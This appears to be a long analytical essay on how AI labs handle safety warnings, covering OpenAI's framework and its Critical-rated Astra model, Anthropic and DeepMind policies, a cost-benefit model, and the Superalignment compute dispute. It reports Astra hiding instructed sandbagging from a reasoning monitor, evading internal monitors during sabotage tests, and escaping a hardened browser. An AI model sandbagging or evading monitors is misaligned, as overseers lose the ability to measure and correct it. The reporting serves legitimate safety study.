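Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its raw scores and three after the adjustment, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI used its discretion to treat Astra as High anyway, as a precaution. A company in a hurry could have used the same discretion to argue against that rating, by stressing the raw scores and the weakness of the two tests.

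A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, but it caught nearly all of them in the same test of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can hide sandbagging, not that it does so unprompted. A rule based on a test score only works if the score reflects what the model can do. OpenAI's remedy is to assume a higher score when a model sandbags, but its staff have to notice the sandbagging first.

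The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal review body that also hears some staff concerns. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and the group assesses how much risk would remain. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep these recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which biases it towards small requests.

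The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can make decisions without consulting it. The company says the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but it can do so before a release only if it learns of the decision in time.

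The advisory group's role may have become looser since the 2025 framework, under which it reviewed every covered deployment. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post on how the company now reviews models at each stage of development, that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording could just be careless drafting in a blog post, but in a rule, "may" would make the review optional.

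The chief executive's duties include "resourcing" the framework, with additional work on safeguards "where necessary". The advisory group can recommend longer-term investments. OpenAI doesn't commit to a headcount, a budget or a share of compute. Its closest equivalent to a staffing rule requires on-call staff to watch security logs around the clock once a model is rated High. In the 2023 beta version, OpenAI assigned the testing and forecasting to a named Preparedness team, which it now denies having disbanded. In the 2025 version, it referred only to "our team".

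The framework names safeguards, but somebody else has to work out what they cost. The pressure to fund them comes mostly from the release schedule. If executives can't release a model rated High without certain protections, the company loses revenue every week the protections aren't ready, and hiring two more engineers can seem inexpensive by comparison.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rules in August 2026. After a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cybersecurity ability. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

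"Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model has the ability. But OpenAI had promised extreme caution even with models it only forecast would reach Critical, so it didn't have to wait for certainty. It announced its response the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and added monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing.

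OpenAI clearly shifted resources in response to the warning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes substantial engineering work and "great cost and delays to frontier research", although some of that followed from the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different model. On August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research given priority.

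Meanwhile OpenAI was collecting better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. That result was suspect because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

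On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It also decided that the safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work by mistake.

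The framework seems to have prompted a quick response, since a test result led to paused work within a day and to restrictions on the product within a month. It was less effective at setting out which safeguards a Critical model needed. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had published example safeguards only for High models, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document eleven days after the first Critical warning.

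OpenAI was therefore working out the Critical standard while Astra was already in use. It paused the work that fell short and continued some of the rest. The rule's wording allows this, because the halt ends once the company specifies a standard. A stricter reader would object that a company in that position can write a standard its current model can meet.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections, such as classifiers that scan conversations, should catch some of the remaining 8.5%. But the framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, and OpenAI published this score without one. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra comfortably passed a mark set in advance or whether OpenAI set the mark to match Astra's score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness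 Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. It also called the Critical cyber threshold extremely high, but Astra reached that threshold less than a year and a half after OpenAI published the definition.

It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI's three posts about Astra between August 7 and September 1 use "we" throughout and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board. The executives may have followed the group's advice or overruled it.

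### Warnings that match no threshold

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk, and rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. If a tester had found that a new model could talk a large share of people out of their political views in ten minutes, that result would have counted towards the model's rating, and a high enough rating would have required a response.

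OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). The company decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either immediate or impossible to undo. Persuasion probably fits the last criterion poorly, since it tends to do its damage slowly. OpenAI still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. It also argued that much of the problem needs solutions from society at large.

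The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to respond to AI persuasion, but thought that this didn't relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility. Without a threshold, our tester's result doesn't oblige the Safety Advisory Group to assess safeguards, and it doesn't delay a release, so the tester has to convince a manager, much as an employee with no test result would.

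A company's own tests can also produce a precise warning that has no number to compare it with. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and when testers asked it to perform certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra obeyed restrictions on what it could write in its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute stressed that it hadn't tested whether Astra actually evades monitors.

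This matters because monitoring was one of the main safeguards that OpenAI had just extended to Astra. The framework lists "Undermining Safeguards" as a research category and requires the safeguards for a High or Critical model to withstand any such ability that staff discover. But it sets no score at which a model counts as too hard to monitor. OpenAI promised to keep investigating and published the finding on the day it released the model. It had a reasonable case for going ahead, since Astra behaved better in other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Executives decided how to weigh that result against the monitoring finding because no rule covered it.

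OpenAI has since proposed something close to the missing threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared industry limits on how capable models may become. A company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. For the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

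The proposed measure of capability is mainly perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from having a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

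### How Google DeepMind's framework compares

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar sequence. The company defines "Critical Capability Levels" and runs early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. An alert leads to a response plan, which, in the February 2025 version, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council approved. That version described levels of security and safeguards for deployment, but didn't specify an amount of staff, compute or money. Google owns the company, so a dispute would presumably go to Google's executives.

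The alert helps anyone who needs resources, because engineers can start work while there's still time to finish it. OpenAI similarly promises to start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Neither promise will help much if nobody is free to do the work. The outside review of Google DeepMind's April 2026 version called its new governance section thin, which suggests that outsiders still have little information about who would free up the engineers.

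### What Anthropic changed in its promise to pause

Anthropic's old rule was the bluntest of the three. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. The policy didn't reserve any engineers or compute, but it meant that late safeguards would delay the model.

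Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. If a new model needed protections that would take three months to build, the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait. Under the new one, it might wait if its rivals were a year behind but carry on if they were a month behind, even though the model would be equally dangerous in both cases.

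Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Risk Reports, which the company commits to publishing every three to six months, describe the dangers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic calls the Roadmap goals "ambitious but achievable" but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. Falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. If tests show that a model can automate AI research, the policy commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals, which it is free to miss.

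The Roadmap comes closer to a spending plan than anything in OpenAI's framework. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, which required staff. By April 2 Anthropic had launched the projects and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. It had also finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Meeting two goals in about five weeks is a decent start, but completing these tasks is not a measure of whether the risk fell.

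Executives at Anthropic still decide whether to go ahead with a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and since the end of April it has also been able to approve the choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but a critical review wouldn't by itself stop a training run or add anyone to a team.

### Whether a rule counts if the company can loosen it

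Critics saw the February rewrite as proof of a weakness in all such policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some of them presumably joined the company, or defended it, because they believed it would stop if it had to. He described the new policy's basic principle as flexibility, but he expected the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

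According to MarketNews, Anthropic credited its old policy with achievements including the stricter ASL-3 protections the company activated in May 2025 and the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted. But Anthropic said it changed the policy because the capability thresholds were blurrier than it had expected, governments had been slow to regulate, and the safeguards for the highest levels were almost impossible for one company to achieve alone. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

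Risk thresholds can be blurry. In OpenAI's biology results for Astra, for example, the number of passes depended on how staff treated refusals. That is a reason to be careful about letting a single score decide everything, but it doesn't explain why a company that is sure it lacks adequate safeguards should carry on.

The argument that the safeguards are too hard for one company to build alone is more awkward for Anthropic. The old pledge mattered most when a model was dangerous and the protections weren't ready. If the company drops the pledge because it expects to be in that situation, the pledge was never going to constrain it much. Anthropic's best reply is that circumstances had changed in a way the people who wrote the pledge didn't foresee. They may have hoped that laws would bind every company by the time the strictest levels applied, and a pause by one company does little good if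 a less careful rival takes the lead. Whether this reply is right depends on how rivals would behave, and Anthropic had some success in getting them to copy the old policy.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a looser rule, which lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, and announcing them in advance is more honest than making an exception later. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, at a time when it is losing customers to that developer.

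Replacing a firm commitment with a goal also weakens the legal pressure from California's SB 53, because it leaves a company's employees with much less to report.

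## Why a company may refuse what a warning asks for

Many warnings match no threshold in a safety framework, and even those that do leave executives some room to judge whether the response is worth its cost. A company can understand a warning, take it seriously, weigh its own costs and benefits correctly and still refuse, because it pays the full cost of a safeguard but would bear only part of the damage from a disaster.

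### An illustrative calculation

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose executives start out thinking that a new AI system has a 2% chance of causing a serious failure unless somebody adds a safeguard. Call this chance p. If the danger is real, there is an 80% chance that someone will raise a warning (s). If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance of a warning (f), which would be a false alarm. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of failure after a warning, q:

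q = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Of 1,000 such systems, 20 would fail, and 16 of those would prompt a warning. Of the 980 harmless ones, 196 would also prompt a warning. The company would therefore receive 212 warnings, of which 16, or about 7.5%, would concern a real danger. A warning nearly quadruples the estimated risk but is still probably a false alarm.

Now suppose that a safeguard would cost $100 million, including the revenue lost to delay, and would halve the risk. A failure would cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Halving a 7.5% chance of losing $1 billion saves about $38 million on average. That is less than the safeguard would cost, so the company refuses.

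If the failure would cost society as a whole $20 billion, the same safeguard saves about $755 million on average, more than seven times its cost. The executives in this example left out $19 billion of the loss because other people would bear it, though they read the warning correctly and hid nothing. Economists call this kind of damage an externality. For society, the safeguard was worth buying even before the warning, since halving a 2% chance of a $20 billion loss saves $200 million on average.

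### Which numbers change the answer

The table changes one factor at a time. The "expected saving" is the average loss the safeguard would prevent, before subtracting its $100 million cost.

| Situation | Chance of failure | Company's expected saving | Society's expected saving | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning yet | 2% | $10 million | $200 million | Refuse |
| One warning | 7.5% | $38 million | $755 million | Refuse |
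| Two independent warnings | 25% | $123 million | $2.5 billion | Fund |
| One warning, with false alarms at 50% | 3% | $16 million | $316 million | Refuse |
| One warning, and a failure would cost the company $5 billion | 7.5% | $189 million | $755 million | Fund |

A second warning changes the decision because the company's estimate starts from 7.5% rather than 2%, but the warning has to be independent. If two engineers read the same log and discussed it before writing, their warnings are much closer to one warning than two. A worried engineer will therefore usually achieve more by getting another team to repeat the test than by collecting colleagues' signatures.

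Noisy warnings have the opposite effect. If half of all harmless systems prompt a warning, a new one barely changes the estimate, and an executive is right to give it little weight. If managers instead drop half of all warnings at random, s and f both halve, and q stays at 7.5%. Each warning that reaches the executives is as informative as before, but they miss half of their chances to act.

The company's decision depends as much on its own loss as on the probability of failure. After a public incident, customers, courts and regulators watch more closely, and the next failure could cost the company $5 billion instead of $1 billion. The same warning then justifies the safeguard the company had refused, even though the system is no more dangerous. In this example, the company changes its mind once its own loss passes about $2.65 billion. This may partly explain why laboratories committed so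 much more to oversight after the incidents of summer 2026.

### What the calculation leaves out

Real companies have more than two options. Suppose that spending $20 million on better logging would cut the risk by a third without causing any delay. That would save the company about $25 million on average, so a purely selfish executive would pay for it while refusing the full safeguard. The company could also investigate the warning. A check that showed for certain whether the danger was real would be worth up to about $30 million, because the company could then spend the $100 million only when it was useful. So refusing to investigate a warning is often unjustified, even when the company has good reason to refuse the safeguard.

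The model also takes the starting probability as given, but people argue about it. An engineer who starts at 6% instead of 2% ends up at about 20% after one warning, which makes the expected saving about $102 million, just enough to justify funding the safeguard. The engineer and the executive could accept the same evidence, use the same formula and reach opposite decisions. Neither could easily prove the other wrong, because serious failures of new AI systems are too rare to give a reliable starting figure.

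Some losses can't be measured in dollars. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade, according to the Irish Times. A company can't lose more than it owns, so beyond that point, greater harm to society doesn't increase the company's own loss. The table leaves out the benefits the public would lose if a useful system were delayed.

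The model's largest simplification is to treat a company as one person making one decision. Real managers are influenced by bonuses, rivalries and past false alarms, and a large refusal may consist of many small choices that nobody thought of as refusals.

### Stock listings, rivals and competition law

The $100 million includes the cost of delay, and several pressures in 2026 made delay more expensive. The article about AI workers urging a pause, reprinted in the Irish Times, also reported why executives hesitated. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to go public within the next year. Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models, so American companies might fall behind if they slowed down. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together.

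A planned stock listing raises the potential losses from both a delayed release and a public disaster. Missing a release shortly before the sale could lower the price of every share sold. A delay that took 1% off the value of a $500 billion company would cost $5 billion, far more than the safeguard in the example. A public disaster in the same months could take off much more, which is a good reason to be careful. But the delay is certain, while the disaster is unlikely and might come after the sale, so the prospect of a listing probably discourages safeguards more often than it encourages them.

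Competition has a clearer effect. Suppose only $20 million of the $100 million cost pays for engineers and compute, and the other $80 million is revenue from customers who would leave for a rival during the delay. If all its rivals delayed for the same period, the company would keep most of that revenue. The safeguard would then cost not much more than $20 million and save $38 million, so the company would fund it, even though the warning is the same.

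That is the best argument for Sam Altman's offer to OpenAI's staff to slow down alongside rival laboratories. He added that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. Fear of antitrust law is an obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Two unnamed people are weak evidence of how much this worried anyone, and a company that doesn't want to slow down could use the argument as an excuse. A law requiring every company to wait would avoid the problem, at least within one country.

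Chinese competition is harder to deal with because an agreement among American companies wouldn't cover it. Executives can also argue that their own caution achieves less if another company will soon release an equally dangerous model. That argument is fair for misuse by customers, who could switch to the other model, but much weaker for a model that escapes during the company's own tests. A Chinese company's release doesn't make an American company's sandbox less secure, so competition doesn't excuse an escape from a sandbox the company left unrepaired.

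None of this proves that a listing or a rival caused any particular refusal. Two reported cases come closer to proving it. Frenkel and her co-authors describe OpenAI's executives putting a release deadline ahead of security worries, and OpenAI reportedly turned down requests for compute from its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

### How ordinary work drifts towards an accident

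The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that those pressures mostly act through small adjustments in everyday work. That would make them harder to resist than if each led to one visible decision. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes out of business; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, accidents happen.

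People constantly try slightly different ways of doing a job, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers push them towards cheaper methods, and they find easier ones themselves. Both pressures move the work away from bankruptcy and overload, and so towards the boundary where accidents happen. The pressure to save money and effort never stops, so a safety campaign can counter it only while somebody keeps the campaign going.

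Extra layers of protection can hide this drift. Dangerous systems usually have several defences, so weakening one has no immediate visible effect. The safety of one team's shortcut also depends on the shortcuts other teams have taken. For example, one team might leave its logs unread until morning because it thinks the sandbox is secure, while another opens a network connection in the sandbox because it thinks somebody is watching the logs. Each decision is reasonable if the other defence works, but together they leave the company without either defence.

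Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions in different parts of the shipping business, including added equipment, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, time pressure from operations managers, and the ship's transfer to a port where the crew had to change its docking procedure. The people responsible were each trying to run their own part of the business cheaply, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that in such a situation an ordinary slip is enough to set off the accident, and that if somebody had prevented that slip, another would very likely have set it off later.

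He drew similar conclusions from court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. But all of these cases ended in an accident, so they don't show how many companies faced the same pressure and stayed safe. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, reproduced the drift he described. This helps check whether the theory is consistent, but a simulation built from a theory can't show how common the drift is in real companies.

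If Rasmussen is right, a company can reject most of what its safety staff want without ever sending a refusal. Managers move a reviewer to a launch for two weeks, then for another two, and after six months the review no longer happens. An outsider won't find a meeting at which executives cancelled it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Engineers notice a problem that the design doesn't allow for, analyse it, decide that it's tolerable and fly again. When the flight goes well, they expand the range of what they tolerate to include the problem, and they judge the next, slightly worse problem against that wider range.

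NASA managers had known about weaknesses in the shuttle's booster seals since 1977, according to Motherboard, which drew on the presidential commission's report. Engineers found damaged seals after earlier launches, though the damage had never been bad enough to cause a disaster. Managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, classified the problem as "an acceptable flight risk" instead of redesigning the part.

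Vaughan found little sign of managers knowingly breaking the rules to save time. They mostly followed procedure, which let them record each accepted risk as a precedent for the next. Laboratories could do the same with a risk register. Recording an accepted risk is good practice, but if the company accepts it because it did so last time, no one has reassessed the risk. OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after a second sighting of the agents' message board looks a bit like Vaughan's pattern, but two observations are too few to establish a trend.

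### How lucky escapes make people bolder

Challenger's earlier flights were near misses, events in which luck helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested how people judge such events by asking students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a success and a near miss. Only the manager whose mission failed received significantly different ratings.

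This matters for oversight because ratings of that kind influence who gets promoted. If two managers both skip a security review, an attacker may happen to pick a server that belongs to only one of them. Probably only the manager who loses customer data will have to explain the decision, although both made it.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers gave participants, including students, information about a risky operation and asked them to choose what to do. Dillon and Tinsley's online companion shows that in one experiment, the groups read almost the same material, but one group also received a paragraph about a near miss. Across these experiments, people who had the near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

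Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and their analysis suggests that near misses mainly reduced the felt risk. People didn't necessarily think that the failure had become less probable. An executive might still say "2%" in a meeting and then decide as if the figure were much lower. Correcting the number in the slides wouldn't help much in that case, because the executive isn't basing the decision on it.

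A safe outcome usually justifies only a little more confidence. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of disaster per launch is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which averages 5.5%. One uneventful launch should lower that estimate to about 5.3%, and ten in a row should lower it to about 3.5%. Now suppose the first launch succeeds but comes back with a damaged seal, which happens in 5% of launches if the risk is low and 40% if it's high. The estimate should then rise to about 9%, but the manager could easily mistake this warning for good news because the launch succeeded.

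The effect of a near miss depends on what people notice about it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on responses to hazards such as hurricanes. In that research, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took bigger risks. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a "resilient" near miss, and uses "vulnerable" for one that draws attention to the harm that almost happened. People are more likely to protect themselves after a vulnerable near miss.

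An incident report could accurately describe the same event as "The sandbox contained the agent" or "The agent got through two of the three barriers." The first description is reassuring, while the second is more likely to get the team more engineers. The hurricane and NASA experiments didn't involve AI executives, who have much more money at stake and more experts to consult. But the NASA staff in the first study were used to thinking about technical risk, and they couldn't reliably tell skill from luck either.

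### Why prevention earns so little credit

Managers who fund prevention have very little to show for it if it works. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, they conducted more than a dozen case studies to find out why so many improvement programmes failed, in industries including telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars. They observed work, interviewed staff and examined company records.

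They found what they call the capability trap. A team that has fallen behind its target can work more or improve how it works. People soon run out of extra hours, so they start to skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once because the machines still run well for a while. Months later the machines begin to break down, the team falls further behind, and it has even less time for maintenance. Improving the process feels worse at first because output drops while people work on it and recovers only later. For a complicated process such as product development, the benefits can take several years.

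Managers in this position often overestimate how well pressure works. In an example from the paper, a team needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and the other four by skipping improvement and training. The manager sees only the six-hour gain, and so overestimates the effect of pressure by a factor of three. Repenning and Sterman stress that talented and well-meaning managers make this mistake, because the benefits appear quickly and the damage appears much later.

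Staff also learn to hide problems. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone exaggerated their progress and hoped somebody else would admit to a defect first. At another, the motto was "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution". That would be dangerous at an AI laboratory, where the person who notices that a model can evade its monitor may not know how to fix it.

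Companies promote the people who rescue troubled projects, and those people tend to favor others like themselves. One project leader told the researchers he had advanced by delivering under duress. The chief executive thanks the engineer who contains an escaped agent, while an engineer who had earlier closed the network port it could have used probably has to explain why other work is late.

Repenning and Sterman studied manufacturing and product development rather than rare disasters. The problem is probably worse for oversight, because a factory that skips maintenance eventually has to deal with broken machines, while a laboratory that skips monitoring may see no consequences for years. Leaders at some companies avoided the trap by deliberately putting the time saved by early improvements into further improvement. Most did not, even though better maintenance would have made their companies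 money.

### When refusing is the right decision

A company that funded every request would waste a lot of money. In the first example, responding to all 212 warnings would cost $21.2 billion and prevent eight of the 16 failures, or about $2.65 billion for each failure prevented. That is well worth spending if each failure would cost society $20 billion, but if each would cost $2 billion, both the public and the company would be better off if the company refused. People who want laboratories to act on every warning need to believe that the potential losses are very large or that the warnings are more accurate than those in this example.

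The same staff may also be able to reduce more risk by working on something else. Suppose ten security engineers can spend the next three months either responding to this warning, which would halve a 7.5% risk, or repairing a weakness in access controls. The weakness has a 10% chance of causing equally bad damage, and the repair would cut that risk by three quarters. The repair removes 7.5 percentage points of risk, while responding to the warning removes 3.75, so an executive who cared only about safety would refuse the request. The company should probably hire ten more engineers over the next year, but that won't help this month.

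Compute involves similar choices. Chips that run a monitor could otherwise run experiments to improve the next one. But if executives have already promised nearly all the chips to training and customers, safety teams have to compete with each other for the rest. A company that then refuses a request because compute is scarce is giving an accurate but incomplete reason, since its own earlier decision caused some of the scarcity.

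A larger safeguard isn't always safer. Rasmussen argued that people tend to adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up, and that an excessive margin can decay unpredictably under pressure. He thought working near a boundary everyone can see may be safer. If a company makes researchers get three signatures for every test, they may combine tests or run them somewhere else, so one check that people actually carry out would be better. Repenning and Sterman write that spending on improvement is itself risky, since new tools sometimes disappoint and investigators don't always find the root cause.

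Evidence from hurricane evacuations suggests that a company can occasionally delay a release over a false alarm without ruining its staff's trust in warnings. This weakens a common argument for refusing, since executives may worry that staff will stop taking warnings seriously if the company responds to false alarms. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave. The study doesn't settle the question for automated monitors, because one wasted evacuation is very different from 500 harmless alerts in a month.

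Some of these reasons can be checked afterwards. If an executive turns down a request because a more serious problem needs the engineers, somebody should be able to name that problem, and the engineers should be working on it a month later. If they are working on the launch instead, the company refused because of the deadline.

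## What safety teams were promised and what they received

Outsiders can rarely check how a laboratory allocated its chips and engineers, because companies seldom commit to an amount in advance. OpenAI did in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the compute it had secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Within a year it had dissolved the main team doing that work, and people who knew the team had told a reporter that executives repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

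### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team on July 5, 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). OpenAI wrote that superintelligent AI could arrive within the decade and that the company had no solution for controlling it or "preventing it from going rogue".

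This warning was unusual because it came from the top of the company, so engineers did not have to persuade managers to escalate it. It should have been the warning most likely to change how compute was allocated.

The work also needed a lot of compute. Companies train models partly by having people rate their answers, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute". Staff would test their methods by deliberately training badly behaved models and checking whether the methods detected them.

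Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the background to the pledge in a 2026 New Yorker article, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Sam Altman had talked about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he began to argue for an in-house team instead. OpenAI promised compute potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told the reporters that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". It therefore helped OpenAI keep worried researchers before the company had provided any of the compute.

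### What the team got

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team received its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that the team's share never came close to 20%. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects between the quarterly meetings, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

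The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI seems never to have budgeted for the pledge. The team had to compete with everyone else for chips every quarter, much as it would have without the pledge.

In the New Yorker article, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

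Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may also have spoken to The New Yorker, so the two articles can't be treated as fully independent. Researchers who want more chips are also likely to think they have too few. But the accounts agree on the main point, and Leike publicly complained of a shortage. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, and its later answer was about whom the compute was for.

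Executives rejected the team's requests for more compute, and neither the team's size nor the type of work it did explains why. OpenAI could have argued that roughly 25 people were too few to use a billion dollars of compute over four years, which is $250 million a year, or about $10 million per person. Safety research also often needs less compute than training the largest models, a point Anthropic has made about its own work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). These would be good explanations if the team had left part of its budget unspent, but it was asking for more.

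Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's support and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to win an argument over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but if the first is even partly right, the team's compute depended on one person's standing with the chief executive, which is unrelated to the size of the risk.

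Leike announced his resignation on May 17, 2024, a few days after Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members.

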